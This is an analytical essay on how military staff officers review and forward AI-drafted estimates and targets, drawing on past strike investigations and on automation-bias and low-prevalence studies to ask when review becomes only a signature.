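If commanders did bypass such warnings, they would deserve more blame than the reviewers in the Belgrade case, who didn't know that the embassy's entry was wrong. The staff officers who prepared the target would deserve less blame if they had kept the warning visible when they passed it on, but not if they had removed it to make the page cleaner.

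AI was part of the wider campaign. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages about one target every 86 seconds. Whether reviewers had enough time depends on how many worked in parallel and how much they had checked before the war.

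The public evidence doesn't show whether AI proposed the school as a target, helped rank it, or had nothing to do with it. A target can stay on an old list for years and reach a commander without the use of a language model. Newsweek reported in November that officials had told the press that over-reliance on AI was one of the causes, but that is weaker evidence than a record of how the school got on the list.

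Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. That doesn't mean the software played no part, because software that accurately displays an outdated entry may be working as designed and still help put a school on a target list. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision. That doesn't settle much either, because that person may have seen only the outdated entry. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

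The Pentagon opened an investigation in March into the strike on a school in Iran and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In September, Iran's president planned to raise the deaths at the United Nations, according to CNN's *Iranian president will talk about a deadly school strike* (2026). The Pentagon had still not released its findings as of November 26, Newsweek reported.

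To assign blame fairly, investigators would need to find out when someone last confirmed what the building was, whether reviewers could see the date of that check, and who approved the target knowing that date. If a language model handled the entry, they would also need to know whether it left out the date or a warning.

### Where the blame fell

| Case | Who introduced the error | Who missed it | Known discipline |
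|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | A CIA analyst | CIA managers and military reviewers | One CIA employee fired; six given administrative penalties |
| Kunduz, 2015 | The aircrew, after coordinates led it to a field | Staff at its headquarters | Administrative or disciplinary measures for 16 people, including a general |
| Tongo Tongo, 2017 | The team's commander and the company-level commander | The proper headquarters did not review an accurate concept | Reprimands up to a major general; the captain's later withdrawn |
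| Minab, 2026 | Not public | Not public | None announced |

Blame fell on senior people as well as junior ones. By the American account, five of the seven people disciplined over Belgrade were managers or senior officials, and generals received penalties over Kunduz and Tongo Tongo. But the CIA gave its heaviest penalty to the mid-level employee it blamed for the mistaken location, while Tenet, who had accepted ultimate responsibility for the intelligence failure, remained director until 2004. This partly supports the argument that blame falls on whoever is nearest to the error.

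An officer who forwards a bad machine draft should therefore expect any punishment to be administrative. Negligence is enough for a dereliction conviction, so prosecutors could have tried to bring some of the military cases to court. But reprimanding several people who missed the same error is much easier than proving beyond reasonable doubt what each should have caught.

Whether staff are punished also seems to depend more on the outcome than the law of dereliction would suggest. If the Belgrade bombs had missed, the analyst's work would have been just as careless, but the CIA might never have examined it.

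These four cases can't show how often bad staff work leads to punishment, because all of them became notorious after people died. Most wrong estimates do no visible harm, and reprimands for them are seldom public. Three of the cases also involved airstrikes, which get far more scrutiny than forecasts of fuel or spare parts. None of the cases has yet produced a public finding about a machine draft, so it's unclear whether an investigator would treat "the model wrote it" as an excuse or as a sign that the officer should have checked more carefully.

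## How well do people catch errors in machine drafts?

People miss a large share of the errors in machine drafts. In two recent experiments, people working with a language model's output accepted or failed to flag more than half of the mistakes researchers had planted in it. West Point cadets did much better, but they were identifying aircraft, which is simpler than judging an estimate.

No published experiment appears to have tested how many staff officers notice an error in a running estimate, such as a misapplied road-march consumption rate in a logistics draft. The brigade at Fort Polk could list only the errors it caught. The best available evidence comes from studies of doctors, students, cadets and paid volunteers, and some of it applies to a military staff better than the rest.

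### Doctors with a faulty adviser

Doctors are a reasonable place to start because, like staff officers, they are trained professionals who make judgments from incomplete information. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the model's ordinary recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

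Physicians who received clean advice scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with clean advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of about 18 points.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the clean cases, the whole loss came from the flawed ones and was twice as large there, at about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the diagnosis. On that assumption, physicians given flawed advice still got the diagnosis right in more than half of the flawed cases. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 percent of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who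 read the bad recommendations.

The trial is small, and because every physician had taken the course, it can't show whether the training helped. It does show that 20 hours of training was not enough to protect them, which is discouraging for an army that tells its officers to distrust and verify.

Experience helps somewhat. The clearest figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 percent to 46. The product was simulated and was not a language model,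 and the review warns against applying the figures directly to practice. But the pattern suggests that an experienced section chief would catch more errors than the artillery officer standing in as logistics planner, but still miss many.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify independently. An officer is therefore more likely to accept the consumption rate in a draft without checking it than to accept the arithmetic.

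### Wrong answers to easy puzzles

A doctor may lack the knowledge to see that advice is wrong, but the puzzles used in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) need very little knowledge. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, as anyone can confirm by adding up the prices, but most people first think it costs 10.

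In the first experiment, 359 people each answered seven such questions. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some questions and the tempting wrong one on others, always with a short explanation.

People working alone got 46 percent of the questions right. Those with access to a chatbot got 71 percent right when the chatbot was correct and 32 percent right when it was wrong. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer about 80 percent of the time.

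That last figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the intuitive ones, and people working alone missed more than half of the questions, so many of those who agreed with the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. The drop in accuracy from 46 to 32 percent is a fairer measure. Participants opened the chat on about 53 percent of the questions where it was set to be wrong. If the chatbot had no effect when they didn't open it, accuracy fell by about 27 points when they did.

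Shaw and Nave call this behavior "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt a machine's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their data show which answers people adopted but not how closely they checked them, so someone who thought hard and still agreed with the chatbot counts as having surrendered.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their own answers from 65 to 77 percent, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. This is a problem for completed staff work, in which officers judge a paper by whether they would stake their reputation on it. An officer who has worked with a model may feel readier to sign without having better grounds to do so.

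A second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. They followed wrong answers from the chatbot about as often as participants without the limit did (72 percent of the time versus 75 percent). The limit mainly hurt those who rejected the wrong answers. Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong overruled it and found the right answer 20 percent of the time. Under the time limit, this fell to 6 percent, because more of them rejected the chatbot's answer and then gave another wrong one or ran out of time. Unlike the participants, a staff officer could forward an estimate marked as unconfirmed.

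In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 percent of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20 percent in the control group. So people can check better when they have a reason to, though these participants still followed most of the bad advice. It's unclear how much of the improvement came from the money and how much from the feedback. Staff officers seldom get feedback that fast, since a wrong fuel rate may go unnoticed until vehicles run out of fuel.

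### Checking a finished judgment

A forwarding officer usually receives a complete draft and has to decide whether to accept it. *EduPanel* (2026) tests a similar decision. EduPanel is a system of three language-model agents that judges videos of teaching. The researchers planted errors in its judgments and asked experts how much they agreed with each one.

The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct judgments. They caught 51 percent of the false positives, where the system reports something that isn't there, but only 40 percent of the false negatives, where it misses something that is. A fuel estimate that leaves out enemy raiders is a false negative.

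The experts also had their own ratings, which they could revise after seeing the system's. They revised 17 percent of their ratings when the system was right and 21 percent when it was wrong. They therefore let many of the system's errors pass without objecting, but adopted few of them. Having one's own answer seems to offer some protection against adopting errors. The officers at Fort Polk had their own answers, but a section chief who first sees the fuel figure in a finished draft has none.

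Showing reviewers how the machine reached its result gives them only limited help in catching errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an AI agent that operates a computer for them. With the usual log of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

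That result suggests printing "assumes 30,000 gallons a day" next to the answer may not solve the road-march problem. The line helps officers who know how much fuel a brigade burns in an attack, but it may only make the estimate look thorough to those who don't.

Some people learn to check after being misled by an error. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. The causation could also run the other way, since students who check more will find more fabrications. If bad experiences do teach people to check, fewer people will learn this way as models improve.

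### Cadets and soldiers

The research on military judgment is more favorable, though none of it involves reading a staff product. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. Participants saw each picture for seven or ten seconds, then gave an answer. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

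People with the least background in AI switched their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent among people with a moderate background and 16 percent among those with the most. Switching wasn't always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. Still, the pattern suggests that officers who have used a chatbot for a few months may rely on it more than beginners or experts do.

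Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against a picture guide. When the AI was wrong in those rounds, cadets switched to its answer about 8 percent of the time and the survey group about 18 percent, after adjustment for differences such as skill at the task.

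The cadets also switched more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time) than when testing was still under way (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the better results but say they can't prove it. The public took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets in 2025.

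Eight percent is far below the 80 percent in the puzzle experiment, and the design of the cadet study probably explains much of the gap. Cadets committed to an answer before they saw any advice, and they could use the guide to confirm it in seconds. The 8 percent also counts only cadets who changed their answer, so it leaves out any who made the same mistake as the algorithm and kept it.

The largest military study found no automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with a replica of an AI system that recommends targets. The sample was 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which Schneier on Security reprints in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants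 were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially when many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky warns against reading too much into a single study.

This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to a machine when lives are at stake. It is weaker evidence on whether they can tell a bad recommendation from a good one. If soldiers approved 60 percent of mistaken recommendations from people and 50 percent of those from a machine, they would count as wary of the machine but would still approve half of its mistaken recommendations. A fuel estimate also looks much less dangerous than a strike, so soldiers may be less cautious with it.

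### What happens when errors become rare

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of errors as models improve and make fewer of them. Psychologists have studied the effect mostly in visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image. In one artificial baggage-screening task, the share of targets that people missed rose four-fold when the share of bags containing one fell from 50 percent to 1 percent, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

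Professionals, too, miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's radiologists over nine months. About 1 percent of the scans in that work showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30 percent of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 scans in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed only 12 percent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work. The settings also differed in that the radiologists knew the second was a study, but Evans and colleagues argue that people should, if anything, have tried harder with what they took to be real patients.

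People may miss errors in machine drafts because they stop looking sooner when they rarely find any. An officer who has checked the source tables behind forty fuel estimates and found nothing wrong may not check the table for the forty-first.

The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several remedies that failed, including forcing people to wait before answering and using an eye tracker to show them which areas they had not yet looked at. Mixing known targets into the search worked better in their own experiments, but it helped most with targets like the ones they had added. If the same holds for text, planting stale dates in practice estimates would teach officers to look for stale dates but do little to help them notice missing raiders.

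A larger share of missed errors doesn't have to mean more missed errors. The number that reaches the commander is

$$\text{missed errors} = \text{figures checked} \times \text{error rate} \times \text{share missed}$$

Suppose a staff checks 1,000 figures a month, and borrow the two miss rates from the radiologists. The error rates here are invented.

| Model | Errors in 1,000 figures | Share missed | Errors that reach the commander |
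|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 12% | 12 |
| Half as many errors | 50 | 30% | 15 |
| 60 percent fewer errors | 40 | 30% | 12 |
| 90 percent fewer errors | 10 | 30% | 3 |

The share of errors missed rises by a factor of 2.5, so the error rate has to fall by more than that before fewer errors reach the commander. If the error rate only halves, more errors reach the commander than before.

That row is pessimistic, however, because halving the error rate would probably reduce vigilance much less than the change the radiologists faced. Their miss rate rose by a factor of 2.5 when cancers became 50 times rarer. In 1,000 scans, they would miss 60 of 500 cancers at the high rate and three of 10 at the low rate. With the old model, 12 errors got through, so if a new model makes fewer than 12, fewer will get through even if nobody checks.

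A large improvement in the model should therefore reduce the total if the workload stays the same, but the workload may grow. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes are costly, gives the example of an agency whose applications triple because AI makes them easier to write. Even if better screening halves its error rate, the agency makes one and a half times as many harmful approvals as before. A staff that uses a model with 90 percent fewer errors per estimate to produce three times as many estimates would let nine errors through instead of three, still fewer than the original 12.

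The count also gives all errors equal weight, although those left in a good model's drafts tend to be the hardest to catch, and three wrong consumption rates could do more harm than 12 misnumbered units.

False alarms give reviewers another reason to relax, because they make up a larger share of objections when errors are rarer. Suppose a reviewer performs like the EduPanel experts, catching 44 percent of errors and objecting to 10 percent of correct items. If 100 of 1,000 figures are wrong, this reviewer raises 44 justified objections and 90 unjustified ones, so about one in three is justified. If only 10 are wrong, the reviewer raises about four justified objections and 99 unjustified ones, so roughly one in 24 is justified. An officer who has to phone the fuel point two dozen times to find one mistake will soon phone less often, and that is arguably reasonable.

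Nobody has shown that the effect is equally strong when people check text. Research on automated aids offers some support for it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more over-reliance errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

### Rejecting a correct draft

Staff officers can also introduce errors by trusting a model too little. Suppose a model uses the fuel consumption rate for an attack and correctly estimates that the fuel will last 48 hours. The logistics officer remembers 72 hours from the last exercise, assumes the model is wrong, and changes the figure. The brigade runs out of fuel, just as it would have if the officer had accepted a bad draft, but the error is entirely the officer's.

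Doctors often fail to use good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to a language model and left others with their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports the results for the 50 physicians who took part. Those with the model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had access to it missed most of the improvement it could have given them.

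Medical Economics reports that about 75 percent of studies on the topic find people overriding algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate, and that the tendency is strongest among highly trained specialists. A study published by the Australian Army Research Centre, which used realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force, suggests that people working with an AI aid may sometimes ignore its data entirely.

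In the West Point study, cadets were recorded as not taking correct advice in 44 percent of the easier rounds with an AI adviser. The arithmetic suggests that this figure includes many cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, so it is not by itself evidence of distrust.

 Practice-round scores point the same way, since the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly without any help.

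Evidence from real clinics is less worrying but ambiguous. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial with real patients, researchers looked for signs that physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. The physicians may have read the assessments critically and reached their own conclusions, or they may have paid them little attention. The trial included no planted errors that could have shown which explanation was right.

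Telling officers to be more suspicious solves only part of the problem, because an officer who distrusts every figure but has no time to verify any will throw out some good ones along with the bad. Officers need to be able to tell good figures from bad ones. Participants who earned money and got immediate feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment improved at this kind of judgment. They followed correct advice slightly more often than the control group and wrong advice much less often.

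### From doctors and students to a staff

Students and online volunteers are the weakest stand-ins for a staff. They have no professional reputation at risk, their mistakes don't leave anyone without fuel, and they haven't spent years learning what a plausible answer looks like. An experienced logistics officer checking a fuel estimate should catch a larger share of errors than they did. Doctors are a closer match, and their results show that expertise still leaves plenty of room for error. Cadets have military training but little experience of staff work, and recognizing a wing shape is a very different task from tracing a number through three annexes.

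Other differences make the experiments overstate how well a staff would catch errors. Researchers usually plant many errors so that a short session yields enough data. In the Pakistani trial, half of the flawed-advice group's cases contained an error, as did about half of the chatbot's answers in the puzzle experiments. A staff using a good model would meet errors far less often, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that it would catch a smaller share of them.

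Most of the experiments also plant a false statement and do not test omissions, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge about their own. Omissions may be common in real drafts. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI tools that write up medical consultations, cites an audit of five such tools in which omissions made up 76 percent of the errors. The study itself found a far lower share and attributes much of the difference to how each study looked for errors. Even the lower share would matter to a staff, because omissions are hard to spot.

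Time pressure is the hardest condition to carry over from experiments to staff work. A 30-second limit on a puzzle is closer to a commander's sudden question than to a 23-hour planning cycle, in which officers are tired, interrupted and working on several products at once. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that the medical trials mostly use written cases, which do not change while the doctor thinks. In a headquarters, the stock count may change while the officer is checking it.

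A staff also has several people who might notice a mistake, while most of these experiments tested people one at a time. If three officers each caught 44 percent of errors independently, they would together miss only about 18 percent:

$$(1 - 0.44)^3 \approx 0.18$$

A captain, a major and a section chief who read the same draft without opening the consumption tables will tend to miss the same errors. In the worst case, the second and third readers catch nothing the first one missed, and the staff still misses 56 percent of the errors.

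## When does staff review become only a signature?

Staff review becomes only a signature (a nominal review) when the officer has too little time, can't see the sources, doesn't know the subject, or has no power to hold the product back. An officer in any of these positions can work hard and still have little chance of finding an error.

Nobody can measure how hard an officer concentrated, but an investigator can usually establish whether these conditions were present:

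| Condition | What an investigator could look for | In the fuel case |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | The draft's length, and when the officer received it and sent it on | Twenty pages arrive 15 minutes before the briefing |
| No access to sources | Whether the officer's account can open the files behind the draft | The consumption table is on another network |
| Too little expertise | The officer's training and past posts, and whether they called anyone who knew the field | An artillery officer has never planned fuel for an attack |
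| No power to hold it back | Whether anyone on the staff has ever stopped or delayed a draft | The estimate goes to the commander at six whatever the officer finds |

### Fifteen minutes for 20 pages

Suppose a model drafts a 20-page logistics estimate with 60 claims that someone could check, such as stock counts, consumption rates and convoy times, and each check takes two minutes. These figures are illustrative, and real checks would vary from a glance at a table to a long phone call. Checking everything would take two hours:

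$$60 \times 2 = 120 \text{ minutes}$$

If each claim takes two minutes to check, an officer with 15 minutes can check seven of the 60 claims in a 20-page estimate. If one claim is wrong and the officer picks claims at random, the chance of checking the wrong one is about 12 percent. A three-page estimate with the same number of claims per page would have nine claims, and the chance would be about 78 percent.

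We can also work out how much the signature is worth to the commander. Suppose one draft in five contains a single serious error, and the officer always recognizes the error on reaching it and sends the draft back. Among the 20-page drafts that the officer approves, the share with an error is

$$\frac{0.2 \times \frac{53}{60}}{0.2 \times \frac{53}{60} + 0.8} \approx 0.18$$

The review lowered the commander's risk from 20 percent to 18 percent. For three-page drafts, the same calculation gives about 5 percent. The officer spent 15 minutes honestly reviewing the draft in both cases, and the commander sees the same signature each time.

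A good logistics officer would go straight to the consumption rate rather than check claims at random. Perhaps only five of the 60 claims determine whether the brigade reaches its objective, and ten minutes is enough to check five. A short review can therefore be more than a signature. But the officer has to know which five matter, and even checking all 60 would not cover anything the draft left out.

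Even an advocate of these tools uses the fifteen-minute figure. Champion (2025), in *How to Become the AI-Empowered Iron Major*, imagines a staff officer in the sixth meeting of the day, some time after 1800. The officer gives a model the meeting transcript and a pile of alert messages, and gets back a summary, a list of tasks and a slide for the next morning's command briefing. The officer spot-checks these, edits the wording and is finished at 1815. Champion, an Army lieutenant colonel, tells readers to validate everything and warns that "the product still has your name on it." But in this scenario, the fifteen minutes have to cover producing the drafts as well as checking them.

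### A medical officer plays a corps headquarters

The jump from three pages to 20 happened in an exercise at the Army's Command and General Staff College during the 2025 school year. Thad Weist, an instructor there, describes it in Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026). For two weeks, 61 students played the staff of the 25th Infantry Division as it tried to cross a river. A division takes its orders from a corps, and the college had one person to play the corps headquarters, a Medical Service officer with limited experience in targeting and in planning intelligence collection.

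The officer used a language model on an Army data platform called Vantage. The model could draw on doctrine manuals, the original corps order and the division's own briefing slides. With its help, the officer alone supplied the students with intelligence updates, damage assessments, the progress of neighboring divisions and guidance on close air support. Intelligence and executive summaries that had rarely exceeded three pages in earlier years now averaged 20. At the illustrative rate of three claims per page, fully checking each summary would have gone from taking 18 minutes to taking two hours.

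Weist counts this as a success and rates the officer's guidance as high-quality, but gives no measure of its accuracy. Mistakes also mattered less in the exercise, because the people who run an exercise are supposed to make things up. At one point the model invented a mass migration that caused unrest behind the division's lines, which gave the students a useful problem but would have been a fabrication in a real corps headquarters.

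The exercise shows how easily one person with a model can produce more pages and write about several unfamiliar fields. It can't show how many errors a reviewer would have missed, because none of these summaries was an estimate for a commander. Weist also warns that model-written products may be long but shallow, and that officers under time pressure may accept them uncritically.

More time would not have solved the medical officer's problem. Someone new to targeting can check that a unit's name matches the corps order, but can't easily judge whether the enemy would put rocket launchers beside that crossing. Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot and frequent ChatGPT user, argues in Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026) that users need a keen understanding of the subject to catch what a model makes up. An officer without that understanding can still phone someone who has it, if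 that person is available and the deadline allows.

### Sources the reviewer can't reach

By the third day of the exercise, someone was feeding the model its own summaries as reference material. The model then began projecting the enemy's movements five days ahead. Weist considers this compounding effect the exercise's most significant discovery.

Even a careful reviewer could miss an error, because an officer who traces a claim to its source may find only an earlier summary by the same model. A match between the two would show only that the model had repeated itself. The reviewers of the Belgrade target had the same problem with their circular database check.

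Champion's advice on meetings can also cut officers off from their sources in routine work. Champion suggests that an officer with two meetings at the same hour can record both and have a model summarize whichever turns out to be a waste of time. An officer who attended neither can check the summaries only against the recordings, and an hour's recording takes 40 minutes to play at one and a half times normal speed. Champion would have the officer play only the recordings of substantive meetings, but the officer may have to rely on the summaries to identify them.

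### When the draft goes forward anyway

Suppose the logistics officer notices ten minutes before the briefing that 30,000 gallons a day looks low. Confirming the rate means calling someone and waiting for an answer. If the officer can't delay the estimate, it goes to the commander before the officer can find out whether the rate is wrong.

Confirming an error makes no difference if the officer forwards the draft unchanged and without comment. Approved drafts are then as likely to be wrong as unreviewed ones, so the commander's risk in the earlier example would return to 20 percent. An officer who can at least attach a warning is in a much better position.

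In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, recalls a similar constraint. A short-staffed team owed Congress a report, and telling Congress there would be no report was out of the question, so Glassman told the team to use GenAI.mil and "do the best you can". About a week later, the team said the result was the best report they had written in five years.

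It may well have been. But the team was judging its own work, Glassman didn't name the report, and people who have heard that a report must go out are in a poor position to say it isn't ready.

In June 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that a model could draft an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200 (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*). It's unclear whether the five hours include checking. Rogelberg adds that the quality of the department's AI-assisted work is not yet clear.

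The demand for these reports predates the tools. Congress required about 500 a year from the department in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020. Michael also complained that only a handful of people read them, according to TechRadar's *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'*. This is a fair reason to want fewer reports, but it makes review inside the Pentagon more important, because a mistake in a report that hardly anyone reads can go unnoticed for years.

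Staff are supposed to review the model's output before submitting it, TechRadar reports, but nobody outside the Pentagon seems to know how it checks the finished reports for accuracy, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). In June, a member of Congress proposed making the department disclose whether and how it used generative AI in any report or briefing to Congress (Jacobs, 2026, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Disclosure would give readers a reason to be careful, but the proposed text doesn't require the department to say who checked the report.

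A report to Congress differs from a fuel estimate because its writers usually have weeks and no brigade attacks based on it. But in both cases, someone has to send the product on time under an office's name, whether or not anyone has had a chance to check it.

### Officers signed for impossible tasks before AI

Officers were signing for things they hadn't done long before they had language models. Wong and Gerras (2015), in *Lying to Ourselves*, interviewed scores of Army officers about the requirements they had to certify. Wong and Gerras, both professors at the Army War College, cite a 2002 count of the training that the Army demanded of company commanders. It came to 297 days, and the commanders had 256 days available. Even a perfect commander could have completed only 86 percent:

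$$\frac{256}{297} \approx 0.86$$

A commander could seldom report 86 percent, because the other commanders were all reporting 100. Officers therefore found ways to produce the paperwork. One captain described squads that picked their smartest member to take an online course nine times, so that all nine soldiers had a certificate. Officers and their superiors signed forms for counseling sessions that had never taken place, checking only that the invented dates didn't fall on a weekend.

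Another officer had to make a slide for every incident on deployment, sometimes with four hours between missions. After a couple of months, the officer was saving old slides and pasting in whichever one resembled the latest incident. Like a bad machine draft, the result had the right format and plausible content, but headquarters couldn't learn from it what had happened.

Wong and Gerras argue that officers who repeatedly sign for trivial or impossible things become "ethically numb", until a signature is just a way to get through the bureaucracy. They also think distance makes false reporting easier, because most officers would hate to tell a superior face to face that their unit had completed training it had skipped, but would mind less if they only had to tick a box. The people who received the reports distrusted them. One staff officer at the Pentagon told Wong and Gerras that nobody believed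 the data, and another admitted to having sent in inaccurate data in an earlier post.

The evidence comes from conversations, so we can't tell from it how many signatures were false. But these officers were admitting their own dishonesty, which they had little reason to exaggerate, and a 1970 Army study had already called inaccurate reporting "rampant".

The Army's instruction to verify all AI output could easily become another impossible requirement. At the illustrative rate, a section that receives five 20-page drafts a day would need ten hours a day to check them. The section chief's signature still means something if the chief can tell the commander "we checked the seven figures that matter most". But if the only acceptable answer is that the section verified everything, many chiefs will probably say so even when it hasn't.

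A good objection to applying these findings to estimates is that the officers distinguished between paperwork they considered pointless and reports that mattered. They said they reported enemy contact and requested evacuation of wounded soldiers promptly and accurately, and some took more care with anything a commander would read. A fuel estimate before an attack plainly matters, so officers might take similar care with it.

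The inputs to a machine-drafted estimate may not have received the same care as the estimate itself. One captain's unit reported for months that 90 percent of its vehicles were ready, although the captain believed they would all break down if ordered to move. The captain regarded the number as a box to fill on a slide. If a model used that number to plan a convoy, a diligent reviewer could trace the number to the official report, find that it matched, and approve the plan.

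### Twenty seconds for a target

The most serious allegations of nominal review come from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published accounts by Israeli intelligence officers of a system called Lavender. According to Fortune (2024), the officers said it scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100 on how closely they matched the characteristics of a militant, and listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. They also said the army knew the system was right only about 90 percent of the time.

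According to a passage reprinted in Longreads (2024), officers had no duty to examine the raw intelligence behind a name, and one source normally spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorizing a bombing. Common Dreams quotes a source identified as B., who said officers checked the machine's choices at first but later confirmed only that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice. B. did this dozens of times a day.

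If these accounts are accurate, the check could catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a man marked by mistake. At the reported error rate, about three of every 30 names would have been wrong, and most of those could have passed the check.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this description in a reply to the Guardian. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It said the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

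Outsiders can't settle the dispute because the sources are anonymous and Fortune could not verify their accounts. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the IDF's systems. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two versions partly compatible and asks whether anyone analyzed and vetted the names again before a strike.

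The IDF's reply describes what the directives require but gives no figure for how long analysts actually spent on the examination. An army can require an independent examination while its officers spend 20 seconds on it, much as the US Army required training while in some squads one soldier took the course for all nine.

Approving a target is different from reviewing an estimate. Lavender sorted people into categories and didn't draft text, according to Programmable Mutter's *AI is a bureaucratic technology. So is fighting war*. The officer approving a target answers yes or no about one person, and a wrong answer can kill that person and others nearby. An estimate contains many claims and goes to a commander, who can question it, compare it with what other staff sections say and decide against it, so there are more chances to catch an error the reviewer missed.

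For the same reason, the Gaza accounts can't be used to judge how often review fails on an ordinary staff. If true, they are more useful as an example of how a check shrinks under a heavy workload. Programmable Mutter argues more broadly that killer robots are a lesser worry than error-prone systems that let bureaucracies do things they couldn't do before, with a lot of mistakes. That argument applies to estimates too.

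### What the saved time could buy

It is unfair to require reviewers to check everything in a machine draft, since they never did so for human drafts. A section chief who received a captain's estimate in 2015 didn't look up every figure, and plenty of raw reports reached a headquarters without anyone reading them closely.

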